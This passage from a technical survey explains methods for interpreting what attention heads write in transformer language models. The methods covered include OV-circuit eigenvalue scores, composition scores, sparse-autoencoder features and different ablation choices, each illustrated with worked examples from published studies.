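| Flip the second coordinate | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Promotes the plural |

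M is easier to use when the head's pattern ignores content, because the pattern then shows which rows matter. A perfect previous-token head adds the row for s to the prediction of the token two places after s, whatever the token in between. If the diagonal entry for "step" is large, the head promotes the second "step" in "step by step". A head that attends only to the BOS token uses only that token's row. A head that attends broadly adds up the rows of all the tokens in the text, weighted by its attention.

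### Testing for copying

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues wanted a simple way to detect copying, so they looked at its eigenvalues. If a row vector v satisfies vM = λv and λ is a positive number, then v is a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. A copying head should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues and a suppressing head mostly negative ones. A random matrix should have about as many of each, and many complex ones. A common summary is:

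copying score = Σ_k Re(λ_k) / Σ_k |λ_k|

This is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Calculating it doesn't require building the full matrix M, because M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_O U E W_V, which is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2 Small.

In the example with cats and dogs, the copying head has nonzero eigenvalues of 4 and 4 and a score of 1, while the suppressing head has −4 and −4 and a score of −1. The pluralising head has 4 and −4 and a score of 0. The head that promotes singulars after "cat" has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 4, so its score is also 1, although it doesn't distinguish cats from dogs. Elhage and colleagues often saw similar behaviour in models slightly larger than the ones they mainly studied, where heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

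In a model with one attention layer, the test classed 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the matrices. They consider positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. Here is such a matrix for "red" and "blue":

| Token the head read | Score for "red" | Score for "blue" |
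|---|---|---|
| red | −1 | 2 |
| blue | −3 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1. But the head promotes "blue" whatever it reads.

Negative eigenvalues are ambiguous too. One head in Pythia-1B promotes opposites, such as "cold" when the input is "hot", and its largest eigenvalues are negative. The head might reverse the part of the vector that separates the two words while keeping the part they share, similar to how the pluralising head flips only one coordinate.

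### Checking the weights against behaviour

The fullest test of this approach is by Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. Their method, MAPS, searches M for known relationships between words. They collected pairs of tokens for 20 relations, including country to capital, verb to past tense and English to French, and applied the method to six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. A head's score for a relation R is:

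φ_R = the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in row s of M

They mostly used k = 10, but k = 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. To find heads that suppress the related word, they looked at the lowest entries instead.

To test whether these scores predict what heads do, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at the last word by U and checked whether "London" was among the highest-scoring tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was above 0.6 for most relations. It was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital, but only 0.36 for mapping a word to its last letter.

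This test isn't very informative about previous-token heads. At "England", such a head reads "about", so its output might have nothing to do with London even if W_OV perfectly maps countries to their capitals. Elhelo and Geva also ran a version in which every head could read only the last word, and most correlations were similar or slightly higher. That version avoids the problem, but it gives a previous-token head an attention pattern it never has in practice.

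They also removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. Here are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy with all heads | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% |
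| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Across ten relations, removing the relation heads reduced accuracy by at least 32% of its original value, compared with at most 13% for removing random heads. It also reduced accuracy on other relations, by up to 33%, but always by less than on the targeted relation. In the Llama models, accuracy on the targeted relation often fell less, but for 9 of 11 relations it fell more than accuracy on other relations and more than it did when random heads were removed.

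This is good evidence that the weights can identify groups of heads that matter for a particular relation. It is weaker evidence about any one head, because Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time. Even with an accurate score, we don't know when the model uses the head. Using MAPS, Elhelo and Geva found 25 heads in GPT-2 Small with operations similar to those of known name-copying and name-suppressing heads, although earlier studies had not linked these 25 to such behaviour. They suggest that the heads might be active in other tasks.

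### Why early heads are harder to read

A list of 20 relations will miss many functions, so Elhelo and Geva also tried describing heads without deciding in advance what to look for. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV enlarges most, relative to their original length:

σ_t = ‖e_t W_OV‖ / ‖e_t‖

Here e_t is the embedding of token t. They then listed the five tokens that the head promotes most for each of the 30 and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it saw a pattern. Some heads mapped a unit of time to a longer one, such as day to month or month to year, and others completed split words, such as "inhib" to "inhibition". Human judges found that GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

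GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers but 20–60% in the early and last layers. The low share in early layers is a serious limitation for content-independent heads, because many previous-token heads are there.

Multiplying by U shows what a message would do if it went straight to the output layer. A previous-token head that feeds an induction head sends its message to that head instead. In "New York", M might suggest that the previous-token head promotes "New" as the next token after "York", which would be a strange prediction and isn't the message's purpose. If M shows no pattern, the head might still have a clear function, with its message used by a component other than the output layer.

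The input end of M has a similar problem. It treats each source as a bare embedding, but after the first layer the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. Some researchers partly correct for this by passing the embeddings through the first MLP before applying W_OV. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a case where connecting weights to tokens was misleading about a feature, a unit that a separate network had learned to extract from a model's activity. The tokens most strongly connected to the feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to its behaviour and didn't activate it. The feature mainly responded to another feature in an earlier layer.

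MAPS also can't detect functions that aren't relationships between two tokens, and Elhelo and Geva give positional features as an example. L1H2 in GPT-2 Small reads position vectors and writes a new position code, but E contains no position vectors and U has no outputs for positions. In GPT-2, one could replace E with the table of position vectors, P. Each row of P W_OV would then be the part of the head's output due to one source position, ignoring rescaling and the effects of earlier layers. Multiplying these rows by U would not make them readable, because U only has outputs for tokens.

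M also omits bias terms. If the values include a bias b_V, the head adds b_V W_O to its message at every position, because its attention weights sum to one. This matters for a first-token head, which, judged from M alone, might seem to write something that the bias mostly cancels, or seem to write little when the bias adds more.

### Matching what one head writes with what another reads

When a later component uses a head's output, researchers can replace U with that component's input weights. Gibson did this for the broad heads in GPT-2 Small, using the input weights of MLP neurons.

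For messages between heads, Elhage and colleagues introduced composition scores. Let W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, so that the attention score is x_i W_QK x_jᵀ before scaling. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the scores are:

key composition = ‖W_OV¹ (W_QK²)ᵀ‖ / (‖W_OV¹‖ ‖W_QK²‖)

query composition = ‖W_OV¹ W_QK²‖ / (‖W_OV¹‖ ‖W_QK²‖)

value composition = ‖W_OV¹ W_OV²‖ / (‖W_OV¹‖ ‖W_OV²‖)

The superscripts label the heads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero if the second head can't read anything the first one writes. If the heads' directions are unrelated, the score is typically about 1/√d, where d is the size of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, 1/√d is about 0.036.

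In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues reported only one kind of substantial composition, between the keys of several second-layer heads and a first-layer head that mainly attends to the previous token. The second-layer heads were induction heads. A software bug caused an error in the original figure, and they later published a corrected one.

A composition score measures how strongly two heads are connected, but not what passes between them. For that, one can again connect the weights to tokens:

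N = E W_QK² (W_OV¹)ᵀ Eᵀ

The entry N_st is the amount added to the second head's attention score when the current token is s and the first head has copied information from t to the source position. Because the first head is a previous-token head, t is the token before the source. An induction head needs large entries where s and t are the same, which should make the eigenvalues of N positive. Elhage and colleagues found that they were overwhelmingly positive.

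Here the attention pattern and the weights together come close to revealing the previous-token head's function. The pattern shows which token the head's output describes, and the weights show that a later head matches that token against the current one. However, the model had only two layers and no MLPs, so few components could read the head's output.

The method works less well in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of heads and MLPs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried it on heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. They suspected that the heads communicate through only a few directions, which the rest of the matrix drowns out. They therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each W_OV into 64 parts:

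W_OV = Σ_k σ_k u_kᵀ w_k

Each part reads one direction u_k, writes one direction w_k and has strength σ_k. They then calculated a composition score for each part separately.

This made some connections much clearer. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, L8H6 helps steer L9H9 away from copying the wrong name. One of L8H6's 64 parts had a composition score with L9H9's queries five standard deviations above the head's average. Two parts of L3H0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, also stood out in that head's connection to the heads that do this steering. Editing such parts changed the later heads' behaviour, so the connections weren't just coincidences in the weights.

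But Merullo and colleagues found no such part when they tested the previous-token head L4H11 against the keys of the induction head L5H5. A likely explanation is that distinguishing thousands of possible previous tokens takes many directions, so no single one would stand out. One direction is enough for simpler messages, such as whether a token has appeared before or which of two names to avoid. *Weights Read and Write Features* did trace a connection between the same two heads, but only by running the model on a sentence.

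The same analysis led Merullo and colleagues to L8H3, a head that earlier work had not connected to L9H9. They could see from the weights that the two were strongly connected, but L8H3's function only started to become clear when they ran the model. On real text, L8H3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next. In a follow-up test, it attended strongly from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork".

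They also did not calculate query and key composition for models with RoPE, because the rotation comes between W_Q and W_K. Many newer models use RoPE, so the simple form of the score does not apply to them, though one could calculate a separate score for each distance between tokens.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Composition scores give more weight to directions in which a head writes or reads strongly, so a few large directions can dominate the result. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ignores strength and compares only the subspaces. For example, it compares the subspace that one head's W_O can write to with the subspace that another head's W_K can read from:

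PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

The θ_i are the principal angles between the two subspaces, the smallest angles one can get by pairing perpendicular directions within one subspace with perpendicular directions within the other. In GPT-2 Small, each subspace has 64 dimensions, so PK runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces. For random subspaces, PK would be about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.11. PK doesn't depend on R because the subspace is the only thing W_O determines by itself.

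The researchers tested PK on 36 heads in GPT-2 Small with known or assigned roles, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that copy names. They ranked all pairs of heads by their overlap and checked how well the ranking picked out these 36. PK averaged 0.40 and composition scores averaged 0.27, where a perfect ranking would get 1 and a random one about 0.25. PK did better for queries and keys than for values. The improvement is modest, and it might be smaller for heads with other roles.

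PK gave high scores for connections from L4H11 to induction heads, while the analysis of single directions did not. One would expect this difference if the message is spread over many dimensions. But the high scores are weak evidence of a dedicated channel, because L4H11's output also overlaps strongly with the keys of many other heads.

L4H7 has even more connections. Its output overlaps strongly with the inputs of many later heads, and many earlier heads write to the subspace that its values read from. The researchers guessed that it might read the residual stream at its own position and pass the information on. They then looked at its attention pattern and found that each position mostly attends to itself. They call it an identity head because of this pattern, but the name doesn't mean that W_OV is the identity matrix.

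Here the weights correctly indicated the pattern, which reverses the usual inference. But the function of L4H7 remains unclear. The residual stream already carries information from one layer to the next at the same position, so it isn't obvious why a model would need a head to do this. L4H7 might be strengthening, changing or deleting that information. PK can't distinguish these possibilities, because W_O and −W_O span the same subspace. Braun and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared the subspaces of previous-token heads. The study also leaves out MLPs, so it would miss a message that an MLP transforms before a later head reads it.

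### When attention corrects the weights

The weights can mislead when the pattern does depend on content, as one head in a small transformer shows. The model has 24 heads and predicts text by Nietzsche one character at a time. The head, L5H0, had a copying score of 0.615, and the next highest score was 0.35. With a correction for the lengths of the embeddings, the character it copied most strongly was the quotation mark. Quotation marks come in pairs, so the head might have been tracking open quotations.

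L5H0's attention pattern did not support this. In test sentences, the head mostly attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current character. It was an induction head, and quotation marks were one of many characters it could copy.

The weights also suggested that the head helped close brackets, because attending to "(" strongly promoted ")". The head often attended to brackets, but it attended mainly to the most recent "(", whether or not it was still open. In "A (B (C) D", it attended more to the second "(", which was already closed, than to the first, which was still open. So W_OV contained part of what the model needed to close brackets, but the head didn't attend to the right positions to use it. These conclusions rest on a handful of hand-written sentences, but they illustrate why an entry in M shows only what a head would do if it attended to a particular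 token.

Researchers can get some information about where a head reads from its weights as well. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a RoPE head's scores can depend on distance:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Q (R_Δ − I) W_Kᵀ‖² / ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖²

R_Δ is the rotation for tokens that are Δ positions apart, and the average covers distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If ρ is zero, the scores don't depend on any of these distances. In four models with up to 7 billion parameters, heads with low ρ tended to have high induction scores, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all had ρ in the lowest 30%, as expected of heads that match content.

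A high ρ means that a head could have a positional pattern, but the head can still ignore position on a given text, so Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity. Since the formula doesn't include W_OV, ρ can't show what a previous-token head writes.

The mistake about quotation marks would be less likely for a previous-token head. The head reads almost every token in turn, so it uses almost every row of M, and a strong entry for quotation marks would affect its message after every quotation mark. The larger risk is choosing the wrong reader, because the weights allow many connections between heads and a model might use only a few of them on real text.

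## Reading what the head writes on real text

Recording a head's message while the model runs involves less guesswork than reading its weights, because the source positions hold real residual stream vectors, including everything earlier layers added. If the head's pattern is content-independent, any difference between its messages at the same position in two texts must come from the vectors it reads.

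### Weighting attention by the length of what it carries

A simple improvement on the attention pattern is to replace each weight A_ij with the length of the vector that source j contributes, ‖A_ij x_j W_OV‖. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, and their version also includes the bias term in the values.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on the previous token, and their vectors after W_OV have lengths 0.5 and 10. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the head's output, and the previous token contributes one of length 0.1 × 10 = 1. The previous token's contribution is more than twice as long, even though it gets a ninth as much attention.

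Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of the values typically varied by about 22% around the average, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token received a lot of attention but contributed little, because its values tended to be shortest where its attention was highest (rank correlation −0.69). This supports the view that BERT's heads attend to the separator when there is nothing to write.

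Common words also had short value vectors. The correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its value vectors was 0.75, while rarity and attention were almost unrelated (0.06). These figures are averages over all heads, but they suggest how a broad head could attend equally to every position and still write mostly about the rarer words.

For a perfect previous-token head, this measure can't change which source matters, because there is only one. It can show which previous tokens produce long messages, but not what those messages encode. In the "red" and "blue" example, the copying, suppressing and swapping heads all write messages of length 1.

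Lengths also ignore cancellation. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead measure how close each contribution c_k is to the sum y of all the contributions:

proximity(c_k) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖c_k − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the contributions are (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) and their proximities are 0, 0 and 1. The first contribution is the longest, but the second cancels most of it. This slightly understates the first two, which together supply half of the sum.

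Ferrando and Voita used this measure to redefine previous-token heads as those that get more than half of their influence from the previous token at least 70% of the time. They found several in Llama 2 7B, and almost all were by far the most important heads in their layers. A head is "important" here if it often makes a noticeable contribution to the residual stream, whatever that contribution encodes.

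### Turning the message into predictions

Direct logit attribution measures how much a recorded message favours one next token over another. It multiplies the message by the unembedding matrix U, after applying the model's final rescaling:

direct effect on a versus b = z_i · (u_a − u_b)

Here u_a and u_b are the columns of U for tokens a and b. The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and every component's output, so their effects add up to the difference between the model's logits for a and b, apart from bias terms.

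Like the matrix M, this method reveals little about an early head whose output is used by other heads. Suppose that in "New York … New", a previous-token head directly adds 0.1 to the score for "York", and an induction head adds 3. If the induction head could find "York" only because of the previous-token head's output, that output was necessary for the whole 3, but direct logit attribution would still attribute only 0.1 to the previous-token head.

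A high value can be misleading too. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer, where later heads erase what L0H2 writes. To track how much of L0H2's message z was still in the residual stream x, they calculated:

projection ratio = (x · z) / ‖z‖²

The ratio is about 1 when the message is fully present and 0 when nothing remains in its direction. It stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. When the researchers subtracted L0H2's message from these heads' value inputs, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads erased the message in response to reading it.

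Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens that L0H2's output happened to favour, and wrote prompts for which those tokens were the right answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model predicted "bottom", and direct logit attribution attributed some of that prediction to L0H2. But L0H2's attribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head wasn't responding to the prompt. The same replacement had a large effect on other heads with high attributions.

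The researchers chose these prompts to fool the method and studied one head in a small model, so it is unclear how common the problem is. It may be especially relevant to content-independent heads, because a head that writes mainly position would also push towards the same tokens whatever the text was about. Comparing prompts with different correct answers, as Janiak and colleagues recommend, helps to expose this constant push. The erased message could still have been useful, because components in layers 1 and 2 had a chance to read it.

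### Splitting the output into features

Sparse autoencoders look for recognisable parts of a message without assuming that it affects the prediction directly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on several models, including every layer of GPT-2 Small. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the output projection, into one long vector c. The autoencoder learns to approximate it as:

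c ≈ b + Σ_k f_k d_k

Each d_k is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f_k is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one position. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts where it is strongest. In GPT-2 Small, usually no more than about 20 features were active at once, and the researchers judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable.

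Each d_k has one section per head, so the relative length of a section indicates how much of the feature that head writes. Krzyzanowski used this to inspect the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. All ten for L4H11 fitted the label of previous-token head. The survey gave more specific descriptions of two other heads that look one position back. L2H3's features concerned short phrases after words such as "both", "every" and "before", and many of L2H5's concerned what follows words such as "under" and "between". The broad heads L0H8 and L0H9 had features for kinds of text, such as writing about cars or lists of nutrition facts, which agrees with Gibson's finding that broad heads summarise vocabulary.

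The survey missed at least one function. It described L1H8 as tracking long-range context, with only weak evidence, but Adler and colleagues later found that this first-token head writes positional information. That information changes gradually and is present at every token, so a search for rarely active features could easily miss it.

All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of heads do at least two different things. That figure depends on what counts as one thing, because a single copying operation could produce separate features such as "the previous token was 'New'" and "the previous token was 'the'".

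Researchers can also use features to correct a mistaken description. Earlier research on sentences like the one about Mary and John found that some heads send a "positional signal" about the repeated name. The features suggested that this signal actually indicates whether the name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of the two layers containing these heads with the output those layers produced on altered sentences. When they changed the names and their positions but kept the order relative to "and", 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained, compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

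Jermyn and colleagues have since preferred multi-token transcoders, which learn each feature together with the mixture of attention patterns that carries it. They often found several features with nearly identical mixtures, so these features must differ in what information they move. This is good evidence from a trained model that one pattern can carry several kinds of information. When the researchers allowed only one head per feature, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. Some information therefore seems to be spread over several heads, and one head's output may show only part of it.

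*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a third method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention, which replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones. Luger and colleagues point out that all three methods give each feature a single output direction. The methods therefore split an operation such as copying into many features, when it might be easier to understand as one.

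### Tracing features through a head

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, connect the features that a head reads to those it writes. They use sparse autoencoders to describe the residual stream as a sum of features. If feature s has direction v_s and strength a_s at position j, and feature t has direction v_t and strength a_t at position i in the next layer, then a head's contribution to the link between them is:

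contribution = A_ij a_s a_t (v_s W_OV v_tᵀ)

They split the attention score in a similar way, into interactions between features at the two positions:

s_ij ≈ Σ_q Σ_k a_q a_k (v_q W_QK v_kᵀ) + terms for biases and errors

One example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". Many links ran from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and most connected an "Aunt" feature to one for "last token was Aunt". Nearly all the strong links went through the same few heads. These links show part of what the heads pass along much more directly than an attention pattern could. They also fit the proposal in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that previous-token heads turn a feature X into a separate feature meaning "the previous token was X". If the source token already has a feature for its own previous token, the head might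 pass that on as information from two tokens back.

Why these heads attend where they do is less certain. On this prompt, their scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" interacting with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The heads might therefore depend on content, but Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position. Feature interactions could also be misleading for a head with a fixed pattern, because the softmax cancels any amount they add equally to every source's score.

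A fixed attention pattern makes it easier to analyze what a head writes, because A_ij does not vary between texts and changes in a link's strength come only from the features. HeadVis, a 2026 tool from Luger and colleagues, lists the features a head reads and writes for any pair of positions. They used it to show, for example, that a head that matches rhyming lines copies what it attends to just as an ordinary induction head does.

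Even so, a link between two features may involve many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with more than forty heads in an ordinary model, compared with five after further training to make attention sparse. The features are also incomplete, and Kamath and colleagues sometimes couldn't trace a computation further back because their features missed too much.

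### Finding out what the message varies with

For a head with a fixed pattern, the useful question is which properties of the source token its message varies with. A perfect previous-token head writes z_i = x_{i−1} W_OV. The vector x_{i−1} can contain the previous token's identity, its position and information from earlier in the text. Regression estimates how much of the message each of these explains:

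z_i = z̄ + α(t_{i−1}) + β(i − 1) + γ(c_{i−1}) + r_i

R² = 1 − Σ_i ‖r_i‖² / Σ_i ‖z_i − z̄‖²

Here z̄ is the average message, α is a vector for each token type, β is a vector for each position, and γ depends on some description of the context, such as the topic or the token before the source. Token type, position and context together explain a share R² of the variation in the messages, and r_i is the remainder.

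For example, suppose a previous-token head writes these four messages equally often:

| Previous token | Position in the text | Message |
|---|---|---|
| red | early | (1, 0) |
| red | late | (1, 4) |
| blue | early | (−1, 0) |
| blue | late | (−1, 4) |

The average message is (0, 2). Every message differs from it by 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, so the squared difference is 1 + 4 = 5. The previous token explains 1/5 of the variation and position explains 4/5.

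Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the whole residual stream in a similar way, into an overall average, a part for each position, a part for each text and a remainder. In GPT-2, the positional part was large, occupied only about 11 or 12 dimensions and was nearly at right angles to the part for each text. A head reading these vectors could therefore pass on one part and mostly discard the other, and splitting its message in the same way would show which part it passed on. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of variation that remains when the task and the current token are held fixed. Late in the sequence, the task and current token explained most of the variation in the models' internal vectors.

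Regression can also distinguish a head that passes on the previous token's identity from one that passes on only its part of speech. The researcher first predicts the message from the token's part of speech, then adds the token's identity as a predictor. If identity improves the predictions, the message contains more than part of speech. The researcher has to measure the improvement on new texts, because a regression with tens of thousands of token types can fit chance patterns in the original data.

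Properties that occur together are harder to separate. "York" often follows "New", so the current token will help predict a previous-token head's message even though the head never reads the current token. Once the regression includes the full source vector, the current token should add nothing, and if it does, the pattern isn't fixed. Adler and colleagues subtracted the average message for each current token. That is a sensible control when looking for position, but it would also remove some of the variation due to the previous token.

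Other patterns need different predictors. For a broad head, the natural choice is the total attention each token type receives. A head that gives all its attention to a BOS token writes the same output at every position, so there is no variation for a regression to explain. If a first-token head also attends to other tokens, the predictors should include the current position, because the head's split of attention can change with position.

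### Information the model doesn't use

A property can explain much of the variation in the messages even if no later component uses it. In the four-message example, an induction head might read only the first coordinate. It would then use only the information about the previous token, although position explains 80% of the variation.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a similar problem with two features that both respond to "green" and promote words related to it. Both were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for colour codes. When the model was asked about the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. These features didn't come from individual attention heads, but a head's message could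 contain unused information in the same way.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which feature in a group of similar ones would change a model's answer. They scored its rankings from 0 for always putting the right feature first to 1 for always putting it last, so guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature most, and adding the tokens each feature promoted improved this only to 0.446. It scored 0.381 when given the activating texts and the later features each candidate influenced. There were only ten groups, but the result suggests that what a feature appears to represent is a poor guide to whether the model uses it on a given prompt.

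## Removing the head or part of its output

Researchers use ablation to test whether the model uses a head's messages, which recording them doesn't show. They replace the messages while the model runs and measure how much its predictions change. What ablation can detect in a head with a fixed pattern depends on what replaces the messages.

### Choosing a replacement

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare three common choices:

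- Zero ablation replaces the message with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average message over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the message that the head writes on another text.

Suppose a head writes z_i at position i in one text and z′_i at the same position in another text of the same length. The difference between the two messages has two parts:

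z_i − z′_i = Σ_j A_ij (x_j − x′_j) W_OV + Σ_j (A_ij − A′_ij) x′_j W_OV

The first sum comes from differences in what the head reads, and the second from differences in which positions it attends to. If the pattern is the same for both texts, the second sum is zero, so resampling tests only the message. If the pattern depends on content, the damage might instead come from the head attending to different positions.

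The first sum can also be zero. A head that attends only to a BOS token at the first position reads the same vector in every text, so it always sends the same message. Mean and resample ablation replace that message with an identical one and change nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the vector. Only zero ablation can reveal the dependence.

A head that writes position is another special case because its output depends only on position, not on the text. Replacing that output with a separate average for each position therefore preserves the position code, while using a single average over all positions removes it.

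| What the head writes | Zero | Average for each position | Average over all positions | Same position in another text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector everywhere | Removes it | No change | No change | No change |
| Only the position | Removes it | No change | Removes the code | No change |
| Information about the text | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it | Swaps in information about the other text |

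Many heads write a mixture of token and position information. Suppose a previous-token head writes (1, 0) after "red" and (−1, 0) after "blue" early in a text, and (1, 4) and (−1, 4) late in a text. Replacing a late (1, 4) with the average for late positions, (0, 4), removes the token but keeps the position. Replacing it with the average over all positions, (0, 2), removes both. Resampling from a late "blue" gives (−1, 4), which has the right position and the wrong token. A researcher who used only the average for each position could conclude that the model doesn't need this head, even if the model relied heavily on the second coordinate.

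### Ablation can do more than remove information

Zero ablation detects the most, but its results are the hardest to interpret. It also removes the head's average output, which was present when later layers were trained and which they may use like a bias term. Damage from removing that constant vector shows that the model needs it, even though it holds no information about the text.

Zero ablation can also disturb the rescaling before the output layer, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If ablation shortens the stream, the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda measured this shortening for L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution to the right token's score was largest. Resampling shortened the stream on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. For another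 head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's score even when the head had been raising it too. No later component could have responded to the change, so only the rescaling could have caused the increase.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare replacements on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail, and asked models to judge them. Let a be the activity of one unit on the original statement and a′ its activity on the partner. The unit was usually a neuron in an MLP, but a could equally be the strength of a head's message in one direction. Replacing a with v then gives a dose:

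λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the unit its value on the partner. Suppose the unit's activity is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4. This is far beyond the dose of −1 that matches the false statement, so the ablation adds a strong false signal when it was supposed to remove a true one.

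The other methods have similar problems. Averaging over the whole dataset gives a large dose whenever a pair's two values are close together, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or near −1, so it either changes little or swaps the signal completely. If a head writes the same vector on both statements, a′ − a is zero and the dose is undefined.

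### Replacing the pattern while keeping the message

Researchers can also replace only the head's attention pattern, for example with Ā, its average over many texts. The head's output at position i is then Σ_j Ā_ij x_j W_OV. This still contains vectors from the current text, which zero ablation would remove.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced patterns this way in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six tasks. Giving every head its average pattern lowered scores by 8% on average, and doing this to half the heads usually made little difference. With RoBERTa, they also tried setting every head's pattern to zero, which removes the messages. These are the scores for the smaller version of that model:

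| Task | Original patterns | Average patterns | All heads set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The task of finding names most clearly separates the effect of the pattern from that of the message. Averaging the patterns lowered the score by 0.03, while removing the messages lowered it by 0.35. When Hassid and colleagues made every position attend only to itself, the score was 0.55, about the same as with no heads. So the heads mainly helped by bringing in information from other positions, and fixed patterns were enough for most of this. The choice of fixed pattern still mattered, because the score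 was only 0.77 when all heads had the same pattern, which faded with distance.

These are old models, and the classifiers could partly adapt to the changed patterns. The models also lost more performance at predicting hidden words, the original training task of BERT and its relatives. But *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, the 2026 study of newer language models with some fixed heads, likewise found that removing heads does more damage than fixing their patterns.

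If replacing A with Ā does no harm, the head's pattern might already have been the same for every text, or it might vary in ways that don't matter for the test. Neither explanation implies that the head is idle. If the pattern is the same for every text, Ā equals A and the replacement changes nothing, whatever W_OV is. We therefore know the result before running the experiment and learn nothing about the head's importance from it.

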